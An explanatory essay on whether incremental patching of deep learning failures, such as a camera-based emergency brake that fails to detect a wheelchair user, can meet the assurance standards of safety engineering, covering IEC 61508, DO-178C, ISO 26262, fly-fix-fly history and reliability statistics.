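# Incremental Patching of Deep Learning Failures and the Standards of Safety Engineering

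## What do safety standards require of a critical system?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, reactor shutdown systems and infusion pumps. Since the Second World War, engineers in these industries have developed methods for deciding whether such a system is safe enough to use, and regulators and standards bodies have turned many of those methods into requirements. They require the developer to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can inspect, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer must produce most of that evidence before the system enters service.

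Deep learning is a way of making software without writing out its rules. A computer adjusts the numbers inside a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until the function gives the right answers on many examples. Cars use these networks to find pedestrians, and hospitals use them to read scans. The networks fail in ways that are hard to foresee, and their developers usually respond with incremental patching, which means fixing each failure individually after someone observes it. Aircraft designers once worked in much the same way, but the US military abandoned the practice for reasons that are also relevant to neural networks.

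### Hazards, failures and residual risk

Automatic emergency braking, a common feature of new cars, will serve as an example throughout. A camera, often with a radar beside it, monitors the road ahead. A computer estimates whether the car is about to hit something and, if the driver does not react, applies the brakes.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its surroundings. Two obvious hazards for the braking system are failing to brake as the car closes on a pedestrian and braking hard when nothing is there. Hard braking on an empty road hurts nobody, but it can cause a crash if a lorry is close behind. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), an edition of the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882, counts fuel in the wrong place as a hazard, but not the fuel itself. Risk combines how severe the harm from a hazard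 could be with how probable it is.

Engineers also distinguish random failures from systematic ones, because the two require different evidence. A random failure comes from wear or chance damage, as when a solder joint in the radar cracks after six years. Nobody can predict which car will suffer it, but a manufacturer with records from many radars can estimate the rate. A systematic failure comes from the design and recurs whenever its triggering conditions do. If braking code ignores every stationary object the radar reports, every car with that code will drive into a stopped lorry unless the driver intervenes, even if the car's parts are new. A second computer running the same code will make the same mistake at the same moment.

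A system can be unsafe even when all its parts are reliable. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander in *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013). Every component worked as specified, but the spacecraft was lost because of the interaction between the sensors in its landing legs and the software that shut down its descent engines. She adds that safety and reliability can conflict, since shutting a system down may be the right way to avoid a hazard. An emergency brake that switches itself off and warns the driver when mud covers its camera is less reliable, but probably safer, than one that keeps operating.

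This calls for both verification, which means checking that the system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking that it suits its purpose. If the specification requires full braking within a fifth of a second of detecting an adult pedestrian, a test can verify that the car achieves it. The car may still fail validation because the specification has no requirement about children on scooters.

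The risk that remains after all this work is called residual risk. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) warns against confusing it with the risk that managers have knowingly accepted, because it also includes risk that nobody has identified. Users bear both. The handbook describes unidentified risk as real and important but not measurable; some of it comes to light only when an accident happens, and some never does. Incremental patching addresses the part that has come to light.

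### The safety process

Safety work follows much the same order in every industry, though the details vary. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, lists the steps as hazard analysis, risk assessment, mitigations, safety requirements, design, verification and validation, then maintenance and monitoring, with certification where the law requires it.

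Hazard analysis comes first because it guides the later work. A fault tree works downwards from a bad outcome to the combinations of events that could produce it, while a failure modes and effects analysis works upwards from each part to what would follow if it failed. For the brake, a fault tree might start from "car brakes at full force with no obstacle" and lead down to a radar echo from a bridge, a corrupted message and a wrong threshold in the software. Starting early helps because Leveson estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant design decisions in the concept, requirements and architecture stages, and protective equipment added to a finished design usually costs more and works less well.

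Engineers derive two kinds of safety requirements from the hazards. In *System Reliability Theory*, a set of university lectures, Rausand distinguishes requirements on what a safety function must do from requirements on the probability that it will do it satisfactorily. "Brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path" is a requirement of the first kind. Requirements of the second kind lead to an integrity level, a grade that sets how rarely the function may fail and how rigorously its makers must develop it. The grade rises with the severity of the possible harm.

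Designers should then follow an order of preference that American military engineers set down in 1962. They should eliminate the hazard or minimise it through design if possible, otherwise add safety devices, then warning devices, and rely on special procedures last. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adds a rule about single failures. Under its guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), designers must assume that any single element will fail during any flight, however improbable that is, and must show that the result would not be catastrophic.

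Verification means gathering evidence that the system meets each requirement, through a test, an analysis or an inspection. The National Academies want the people who do this to be separate from those who wrote the requirements and built the system.

The obligation continues after release, because any later change can invalidate the safety evidence. The aims of the 1977 military standard include preventing modifications from degrading a system's inherent safety and minimizing retrofits through good early work. After any modification to a certified aeroplane, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. The assessment may end in a short statement that the existing analysis still holds, or it may lead to a new plan for showing compliance. An update to the braking software would call for a similar assessment of which requirements it affects and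 which evidence it makes out of date.

### How rarely may a critical function fail?

The most widely used general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. According to the IEC's overview, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), engineers can apply the standard directly in many industries, and many other standards are based on it. One of these is the car industry's ISO 26262. Aircraft software has a separate standard, DO-178C.

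IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels and sets target failure measures for them in two tables. One table limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures for functions that operate continuously or are called on more than once a year.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours of operation per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
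| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion |

The other table covers functions needed once a year or less, and limits the probability that the function fails when needed to between one in ten and one in a hundred at level 1, and between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand at level 4. An emergency brake needs both measures. A driver may need it less than once a year, so a missed braking is naturally a failure on demand, but unwanted braking can happen in any hour of driving and is better measured as an hourly rate. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, total 300 million hours, so a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would mean 3,000 unwanted brakings a year across the fleet, and 10⁻⁸ would mean three.

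Aviation sets a stricter limit for its worst failures. The FAA grades failure conditions by severity and limits the probability of each per flight hour to the order of 10⁻⁵ or less for major conditions, 10⁻⁷ or less for hazardous ones, and 10⁻⁹ or less (one in a billion) for catastrophic ones. A catastrophic condition would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of that type.

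The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that design-related hazards in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such hazards together. Checking the sum over every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA adopted the substance of the British guidance in 1982 and has kept the value, reasoning that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also warns that the number alone is never enough, and that if experience indicates a failure can occur, a calculation to the contrary does not satisfy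 the rule.

Engineers reach such small numbers by multiplication. Suppose that at any given time there is a one in a thousand chance that a backup has failed unnoticed. If the main unit fails once in a million flight hours, both are lost at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. This calculation holds only if the two failures are independent. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, which the applicant cannot do for two channels that share a software error.

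### Why regulators judge software by how people made it

Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic, and a manufacturer cannot look up their rate in a table of parts. The FAA still considers exhaustive testing a suitable way to find errors in simple systems with few functions. But it notes that for complex or highly integrated systems, it may be impossible to determine every state the system can be in, or impractical to run the number of tests required.

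Safety standards instead require development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, the design and the implementation. The worse the effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous the work has to be. In practice, developers show that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that a fault in one part doesn't spread to others.

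A record of careful work is indirect evidence. It suggests that few errors remain, but no accepted formula turns it into a failure rate, and tests can seldom confirm a rate as low as the targets. Leveson would not put much weight on the rate anyway. She argues that if engineers knew enough about a design error to give it a probability, they would do better to remove it. She also observes that in most accidents involving software, the software did exactly what its makers intended. The requirements were wrong, and more reliable compliance with them would have changed little. Her objection does not refute the case for disciplined development, but it means that safety also depends heavily on the hazard analysis, where someone has to think of the stopped lorry or the child on the scooter before the code is written.

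### Fly-fix-fly

Early aircraft designers relied much more on trial and error. They designed an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, fixed the problem and flew again. This became known as fly-fix-fly, and according to *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, it worked best with aircraft that flew low and slow.

Dissatisfaction with this approach is almost as old as the jet age. The Air Force handbook traces the alternative to two papers of 1946. Amos Wood called for a continuous focus on safety in design, with analysis before accidents as well as after them, and William Stieglitz wrote that "safety must be designed and built into airplanes" just as performance and stability are. The idea gained momentum through the 1950s, and intercontinental missiles then made it urgent. During the development of the Atlas and Titan missiles,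 nobody was specifically responsible for safety. Each designer was responsible for the reliability of his own component, and problems where components met went unnoticed. Four of the Air Force's 71 operational Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing within eighteen months. Leveson remarks that the Air Force had been used to blaming pilots for most accidents, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large percentage of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management.

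In 1962 the Air Force issued BSD Exhibit 62-41, a safety specification for ballistic missiles that required contractors to analyse and classify hazards systematically and to submit their safety procedures for approval. The Minuteman missile became the first weapon with a formal safety programme written into its contract. The Air Force issued a broader specification in 1963, and in July 1969 the Department of Defense published MIL-STD-882, which applied to all the services and covered the full life of a system, from concept to disposal. The 1977 edition introduced the formal acceptance of risk and, with it, categories for how often a hazard might occur. The 1984 edition was the first to treat software in any detail. The standard is still in force, most recently as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). AcqNotes, an unofficial guide to US defence procurement, lists artificial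 intelligence and autonomy among the sources of hazard that the safety process must now assess.

Engineers abandoned fly-fix-fly mainly because a single failure could do too much harm. A nuclear weapon or a crewed spacecraft has to be safe the first time, and fly-fix-fly improves a design only after an accident. Engineers also had too little experience to learn from. According to Leveson, designers of missiles and spacecraft kept introducing unproven technology with few chances to test it, whereas designs in civil aviation and nuclear power changed slowly enough for engineers to apply lessons from one generation to the next.

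Cost was also a consideration. The Air Force Safety Agency estimates that 66 safety changes to the F-14 fighter between 1973 and 1982 cost at least $110 million, while the contractor's part of the aircraft's safety programme cost about $5 million over ten years. The evidence that such programmes prevent accidents is weaker. Through 1981, the F-14, whose airframe had a formal safety programme, had 5.77 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 9.52 for the older F-4, which had no such programme. According to the handbook, this comparison proves little because the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractor and operating environment.

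The military rejected relying on accidents as the main way to find flaws in a design, but none of these engineers proposed to stop learning from them. MIL-STD-882 requires developers to use safety data from earlier systems, and Leveson treats experience as essential.

### How developers train a network, and how they patch it

An emergency brake built on a neural network still contains ordinary code, but the network decides whether there is a pedestrian in the picture. The network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It receives the picture as a grid of pixel values. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation and passes the new values to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. The last one produces a score, say 0.93 for "pedestrian".

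The weights start out more or less random. To train the network, developers collect a large set of pictures and have people mark what each contains. The computer runs a batch of pictures through the network and measures the error with a formula called the loss, which is large when the score is far from the right answer. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and the computer moves all the weights a little that way. It repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, training looks for weights w that make the average loss small:

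L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the pictures, y₁ to yₙ are the right answers, f is the network, and ℓ is the loss on one picture. Afterwards the developers measure the error rate on pictures they held back.

Nobody gives the network a written description of a pedestrian. As the National Academies put it, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, and since nobody can collect an example of every possible input, that specification is always incomplete. A network can also have a low average error while failing on every example of a rare case. If ten pictures in a set of 100,000 show a wheelchair user at dusk, a network that gets only those ten wrong has an error rate of 0.01 percent. The National Academies note that learning methods tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes on less common ones.

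After the car goes on sale, it fails one evening to brake for a wheelchair user. The developers learn of this from a crash report or the car's own recordings. They search their stored data for similar scenes, stage or simulate more, and have people label the results. Then they train the network further with the new images included, or they add a rule outside it, such as requiring the car to brake for any large object the radar detects in its path, regardless of the camera network's output. They test the new version on wheelchair users at dusk and on their standard collection of older cases, then send it to the fleet as a software update. They repeat the process when the next failure occurs.

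Systems that work among the public need some loop of this kind. The National Academies call these settings open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle and object will appear even within the conditions the system was designed for. They conclude that developers need an "outer loop" of detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining, but they include it alongside hazard analysis, requirements and independent verification. Many developers of deep learning systems get most of their confidence in a system from this loop, which is basically a faster version of fly-fix-fly.

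Speed might make a difference, because a fleet of a million cars gathers experience far faster than a squadron of test aircraft, and an update can reach every car within days. Most single failures of an emergency brake also do far less harm than an exploding missile. But the standards require grounds to believe that residual risk is acceptably low, including the risk nobody has identified, and each round of patching addresses a failure somebody has already seen. How much can a regulator learn from a record of repaired failures about failures that have not happened yet?

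## Why do trained networks not fit these standards?

If developers could certify a trained network the same way as other software, a regulator would have less need to judge it by its record of repairs. The main software standards they would have to meet are DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars. Both set out the work developers must do and the evidence they must keep, and both demand more as the possible harm grows. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. ISO 26262 has four integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest.

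Both standards are written for a process in which engineers turn general requirements into detailed ones, then into a design and code, checking each step against the one before. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), the reasoning behind the car standard is that developers who work with adequate rigour can reduce the residual risk from software failure to an acceptable level. In practice, rigour means using a list of specific methods, many of which do not work on a trained network.

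### Requirements and traceability

ISO 26262 assumes that developers can specify each component completely. For a pedestrian detector, they can write a reasonable top-level requirement, "Identify pedestrians in the car's path", and trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. But at the next level down, the standard expects a description precise enough to build from, which would have to settle whether someone pushing a bicycle or a worker standing waist-deep in a manhole is a pedestrian. People answer such questions at a glance, but *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) cites evidence that rules capture everyday categories only partly and must be supplemented with examples. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a slide deck by the chairs of aviation's committee on artificial intelligence, also uses pedestrian detection as an example of a task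 that is hard to specify.

Developers can still write partial requirements. For example, Salay and his co-authors suggest specifying that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, so that the software can discard any taller detection. That would remove some false alarms, but it would not help a pedestrian whom the network fails to detect.

Training examples take the place of a specification for a trained network, but they are an inadequate substitute. They are always incomplete, and if they were the specification, nobody could call them wrong. For instance, if the examples included no wheelchair users, a system that did not brake for them would still meet its specification.

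Another option is to require a success rate. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) considers a requirement that a network recognise an object with 98 percent probability. A test can show that the network does so on a given set of pictures. The developers must then show that failures in the remaining 2 percent of cases do not endanger anyone, and that the rate also holds for pictures outside the test set. Researchers do not yet know how to predict the rate on those other pictures accurately.

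The next requirement is traceability. In a conventional braking program, an engineer can point to the line that compares the distance to an obstacle with a threshold, and name the requirement behind it and the test that exercises it. DO-178C requires such links in both directions, so that engineers can find requirements that no code implements, as well as code that may do something nobody asked for. In a neural network, a training algorithm sets the weights that determine behaviour. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, reviewed the standard's objectives and judged it practically impossible to match individual weights to functions. Developers can trace a requirement to the pictures they collected for it, but, as Luettig and colleagues point out, this leaves a gap between what the requirements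 specify and what the trained network does.

### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code is reached by tests based on its requirements. Unreached code suggests a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires a strict form of structural coverage, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

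Suppose the car should brake only if both the camera and the radar detect an obstacle, but the programmer typed "or" instead of "and".

| Test | Camera | Radar | Correct code ("and") | Faulty code ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | obstacle | obstacle | brake | brake |
| 2 | clear | clear | no braking | no braking |
| 3 | obstacle | clear | no braking | brake |
| 4 | clear | obstacle | no braking | brake |

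The faulty code passes tests 1 and 2, even though they produce both outcomes and include both readings from each sensor. MC/DC also requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the radar reading, and tests 1 and 4 only in the camera reading, so tests 1, 3 and 4 form a full set. Test 4 reveals that the faulty code would make the car brake for a radar echo from a bridge. A decision with n independent conditions usually needs about n + 1 tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible combinations.

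The coverage rule works for conventional programs because they make their choices at visible branches. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and nearly every image runs all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage. A network can therefore satisfy the rule without yielding the information the rule is meant to provide.

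Some researchers have proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is one of the weighted sums inside a layer, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Goodloe considers such coverage easy to achieve and not very meaningful. For example, a toy network might have one neuron that outputs u = 1 for an upright human shape and another that outputs w = 1 for wheels, with the car braking when u − 2w is above zero. The car correctly brakes for a person on foot (1 − 0 = 1) and correctly doesn't brake for a bicycle parked by the road (0 − 2 = −2). These two tests activate every neuron, but the car fails to brake for a wheelchair user (1 − 2 = −1).

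The fault comes from a combination of activations that neither test produced. With two neurons, a developer could test all four combinations. A network of a thousand neurons, each either on or off, has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 300 digits. The neurons of real networks also rarely represent anything as easy to identify as wheels.

### Review and change

ISO 26262 also relies on people reading the software. It calls for small components that each focus on one job, and it includes inspections and walk-throughs, in which colleagues go through the design or code step by step. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) observe in *Safely Entering the Deep* that a modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and that source code review does not apply to it. Their workshops with Swedish automotive engineers confirmed that the standard largely conflicts with the nature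 of deep networks. The mismatch is greatest when a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because there are then no separate units to review. Salay and his co-authors recommended in 2017 that the standard not encourage such designs, but parts of the industry have moved towards them. Luettig and his co-authors describe version 12 of Tesla's driving software as a significant step in that direction.

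The first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011, has 75 software techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units. In a 2017 study, Salay and colleagues judged that about 40 percent of these 34 would not work at all on a learned component. The rest would work either as they stood or after some adaptation. Most of those, such as testing inputs at the edges of their permitted range, treat the component as a closed box. The highly recommended techniques that still applied were concentrated at the lower integrity levels, where safety depends on them least.

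The 40 percent figure somewhat overstates the danger. One of the inapplicable techniques is a ban on reusing variable names, which has no meaning for a network. The study found that the standard's bias towards languages such as C makes it awkward for other mature styles of programming too. The study proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique, so that developers could achieve that purpose by other means.

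In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki separated two causes of the problem, the missing specification and the unreadable design. They counted 83 methods, gave double weight to those the standard highly recommends, and calculated the share that would remain usable in each case, averaged over the four integrity levels.

| Condition | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable design | 50% | 52% |
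| Specification, unreadable design | 26% | 97% |

So developers who use a network for a task they can specify lose almost none of the tests but most of the reviews and analyses. A pedestrian detector has neither a specification nor a readable design, so at most the lower figure in each column applies to it, about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods. These figures are weighted counts of the methods the researchers judged applicable, and they do not measure how many faults would go undetected.

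The last demand concerns updates. When an engineer changes a conventional program, the links between requirements, code and tests show which evidence the change affects. Retraining a network, however, can alter every weight. Many sets of weights also fit the training data about equally well, and retraining may produce a different set even when the data have not changed. Salay and his co-authors warn that this makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. An engineer who adds pictures of wheelchair users to the training data can't tell from the new network's structure whether it still handles cyclists as before. In aviation, any software update to a certified system triggers a new certification, which is slow and expensive, and incremental patching would require one for every patch.

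### What the aviation industry concluded

In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, created a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation. By 2021 it had more than 500 members, including engineers from Airbus and Thales and representatives of the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Its first report, issued by SAE International as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and by EUROCAE as *ER-022*, is a gap analysis that compares existing aviation standards with the way people develop learned components. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the committee concluded that the existing standards are inadequate for certifying artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems, and that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance.

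Many of the report's concerns match the problems above. It also notes that gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour, and that it is difficult to connect a component with statistical performance to systems whose designers expect fixed behaviour. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later presentation by the committee, attributes much of the mismatch with the standards to the fact that a machine produces the detailed design of a network, whereas humans design conventional software for other humans to read and audit.

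To work within the existing rules, Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the finished network as low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write code. Those requirements would fail DO-178C's checks for traceability and test coverage. But at level D, the second lowest, DO-178C does not apply its objectives for low-level requirements, so these failures would not prevent compliance. The analysis covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service.

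Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who is free to ignore it. The company chose a level D function and gave the FAA details of the network's design, training data, intended operating conditions and test results. Bezzecchi and his co-authors, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance. The example shows that existing procedures can accommodate a neural network when the consequences of error are slight. It is little help in certifying a brake, and even the committee's 2025 draft of a new standard for learned components goes no higher than level C.

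### Why the failures are hard to foresee

Hazard analysis depends on people imagining what might go wrong, and reading conventional code can help them do this. A reviewer who reads a rule telling a car to ignore stationary objects can predict that the car will hit a stopped lorry. A trained network contains no such rule to read, and it may have learned something its developers would never have thought to write.

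In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The National Academies describe a system built to tell bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Training reinforces any feature that reduces the loss, as snow did here. Held-back test pictures often come from the same collection and contain the same coincidence, so the measured error rate can stay low. Engineers can expose the shortcut by changing the background, but they first have to suspect that the background matters. A pedestrian detector might similarly rely on pavements or zebra crossings, and then miss a person on a motorway.

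Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. They work partly because many tiny changes can add up to a large one. For example, a neuron might add up 100,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the sum, each change adds only 0.0001, but together they add 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10, which may be enough to reverse the decision. If the changes go in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the sum typically moves by about 0.03. Tests with random noise could therefore run for a very long time without finding the failure.

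Researchers measure resistance to such attacks with public benchmarks such as RobustBench, which records how often a network still classifies a picture correctly after an attacker has made limited changes to it. In 2025 the National Academies reported that, despite progress, the best results were not much above 70 percent. This figure measures accuracy under deliberate attack, so it doesn't mean that a network would get three in ten pictures wrong on the road. Researchers have, however, also fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers. The result matters for ordinary safety too, because engineers can't test every picture and have to assume that a network which handles two similar pictures correctly will also handle the ones in between. Adversarial examples show that this assumption can fail very close to a picture the network gets right.

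Out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the network was trained on, can occur without an attacker. A detector trained on clear photographs of stop signs has difficulty with signs in harsh conditions. The National Academies also describe a robot whose success rate at grasping objects fell drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of its gripper. Medical scanners often have a milder version of the problem because developers train them at a university hospital, then sell them to hospitals with a different mix of patients. The problem can affect even very simple tasks. Luettig and his co-authors built a small network for aircraft cabins that identifies lights by their electrical behaviour. Their safety assessment found that the system could cause a fire, which they classed as catastrophic, if it mistook another device for a light and tried to operate it. They had to add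 a check for unfamiliar inputs.

Perhaps the most common surprises involve familiar things in a combination absent from the training data. Suppose a developer lists ten kinds of road user, ten postures, ten things a person might carry, ten backgrounds, ten kinds of weather and ten kinds of light. That makes a million combinations, and a set of 100,000 pictures with one person in each can show at most a tenth of them. Most of the rest will cause no trouble, because networks do generalise, but the developer cannot tell in advance which combinations will cause trouble.

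The National Academies recommend that developers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and collect enough data to meet it. This would prevent training from sacrificing accuracy on rare cases to raise the average, at least in the listed scenarios. They acknowledge that the approach assumes the training data vary in all the ways that matter, which nobody can check before the system is in use. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

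### Conventional software fails too

Supporters of learned components can rightly reply that ordinary software also contains faults nobody foresaw, and that no standard has ever guaranteed otherwise. Salay and Czarnecki accept that programmed software has its own error rate, and note that ISO 26262 concentrates on careful development instead of measuring that rate. Under the aviation committee's draft, a learned component could qualify with open problem reports, which are records of known faults that remain unfixed. A network also fails in the same way as faulty code, by giving a wrong output for some input, and the 2017 study concluded that ISO 26262's existing methods of failure analysis still apply.

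Aviation also has long experience with equipment whose performance is probabilistic. Luettig and his co-authors give the example of automatic landing systems, whose touchdown point varies with the wind and the aircraft's weight. The manufacturer may show compliance by making at least 46 successful approaches in a range of conditions. Engineers can plan these test flights because they know what makes a landing vary, but nobody has a comparable list of what makes pictures of streets vary.

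The missing specification is also more a problem with the task than with the network. A hand-written pedestrian detector would lack a complete definition of "pedestrian" too, and would probably work less well. Goodloe says that engineers use machine learning for perception because it currently performs best. He advises concentrating on tasks that can be specified precisely, such as warning aircraft of a collision. This advice would rule out most uses of cameras.

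The reply is much weaker on evidence. A record of careful development is useful evidence because its methods are known to catch faults. MC/DC catches the mistyped "or", and a reviewer can spot the rule about stationary objects. If the same methods cannot find the equivalent faults in a network, a record of using them gives little evidence of how many remain. Repair also differs, because a programmer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and work out what else depends on it, but a network that ignores wheelchair users has no such line.

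The error rates of trained networks are also far from what the standards require. A car that failed to recognise 2 percent of the pedestrians it needs to brake for would meet only the lowest integrity level that IEC 61508 sets for functions needed once a year or less. The highest level requires a rate at least 200 times lower. A car takes many pictures as it approaches someone, which gives it more chances to recognise them, but a network that cannot recognise a wheelchair in one picture may well miss it in the next.

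Finally, conventional methods have a record of safe service. Luettig and his co-authors describe a chicken-and-egg problem for networks in aviation. Standards are supposed to codify practices that have worked in flight, but a system needs certification before it can fly. Car makers have avoided this by releasing beta versions on public roads and expecting the driver to step in when something goes wrong. Much of the case for their networks therefore rests on how many hours they have driven and what happened during that time.

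## How far can fixing failures one by one reduce risk?

A developer who patches failures as they appear can show a regulator how long the system has run without failing and how many failures the team has fixed. Decades ago, statisticians worked out how much such records can prove about conventional software. Most of their results also apply to trained networks because they depend only on when the software fails, not on how it works internally.

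### Hours without a failure

Suppose an emergency brake activates for no reason at a constant average rate of p times per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−pn). If p is high, a long clean run is unlikely, which is why a clean run counts as evidence. By convention, engineers claim a rate below p "with 95 percent confidence" once a system with rate p would have had only a 5 percent chance of doing so well:

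e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

For a function needed only occasionally, n is the number of demands instead of hours. The table applies the formula to one car running day and night and the fleet described earlier, a million cars each driven 300 hours a year.

| Rate to support, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One car | A million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 9 hours |
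| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 10 years |

A system that only just meets its target has a 5 percent chance of passing this test. A system with a failure rate one-tenth of the target passes about three times in four. If one failure occurs during the test, the exposure needed rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to road deaths. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. A perfect record is unlikely, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate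 like that of human drivers to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars, with some 96 deaths. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so a few million miles would be enough to learn something about their rates.

Commercial fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars, so the distances are easier to cover than they were in 2016. But human drivers are a fairly lenient benchmark. At 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 270 times the rate aviation allows for a single catastrophic failure condition.

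The formula also assumes that failures are random and independent. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, call this assumption clearly questionable for software, because every copy contains the same defects. A million cars that all drive on dry roads in the same few cities also provide little evidence about snow. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) point out in *CUBICS* that a single overall rate is especially misleading for a network, because its performance depends so much on context. They divide a system's intended operating conditions into situations, such as a windy night with rain, and keep a separate estimate for each. Separate estimates show where evidence is thin, but they require more driving. If rainy nights account for 1 percent of driving, collecting 3/p hours of rainy nights takes 300/p hours on the road.

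### Two papers from 1993

In papers published in 1993, two pairs of researchers each concluded that nobody could show, before software enters service, that it meets a target such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

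Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, then asked whether repair could shorten the wait. In an earlier experiment, researchers had removed the bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first repair and the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve in which each repair divides the failure probability by the same factor, about four for this program, and extended it to the target. The curve generously assumes that repairs never become less effective. The program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even for a slow system that receives one input a minute, with tests running a thousand times faster than real time, it would take between 19 and 66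 years.

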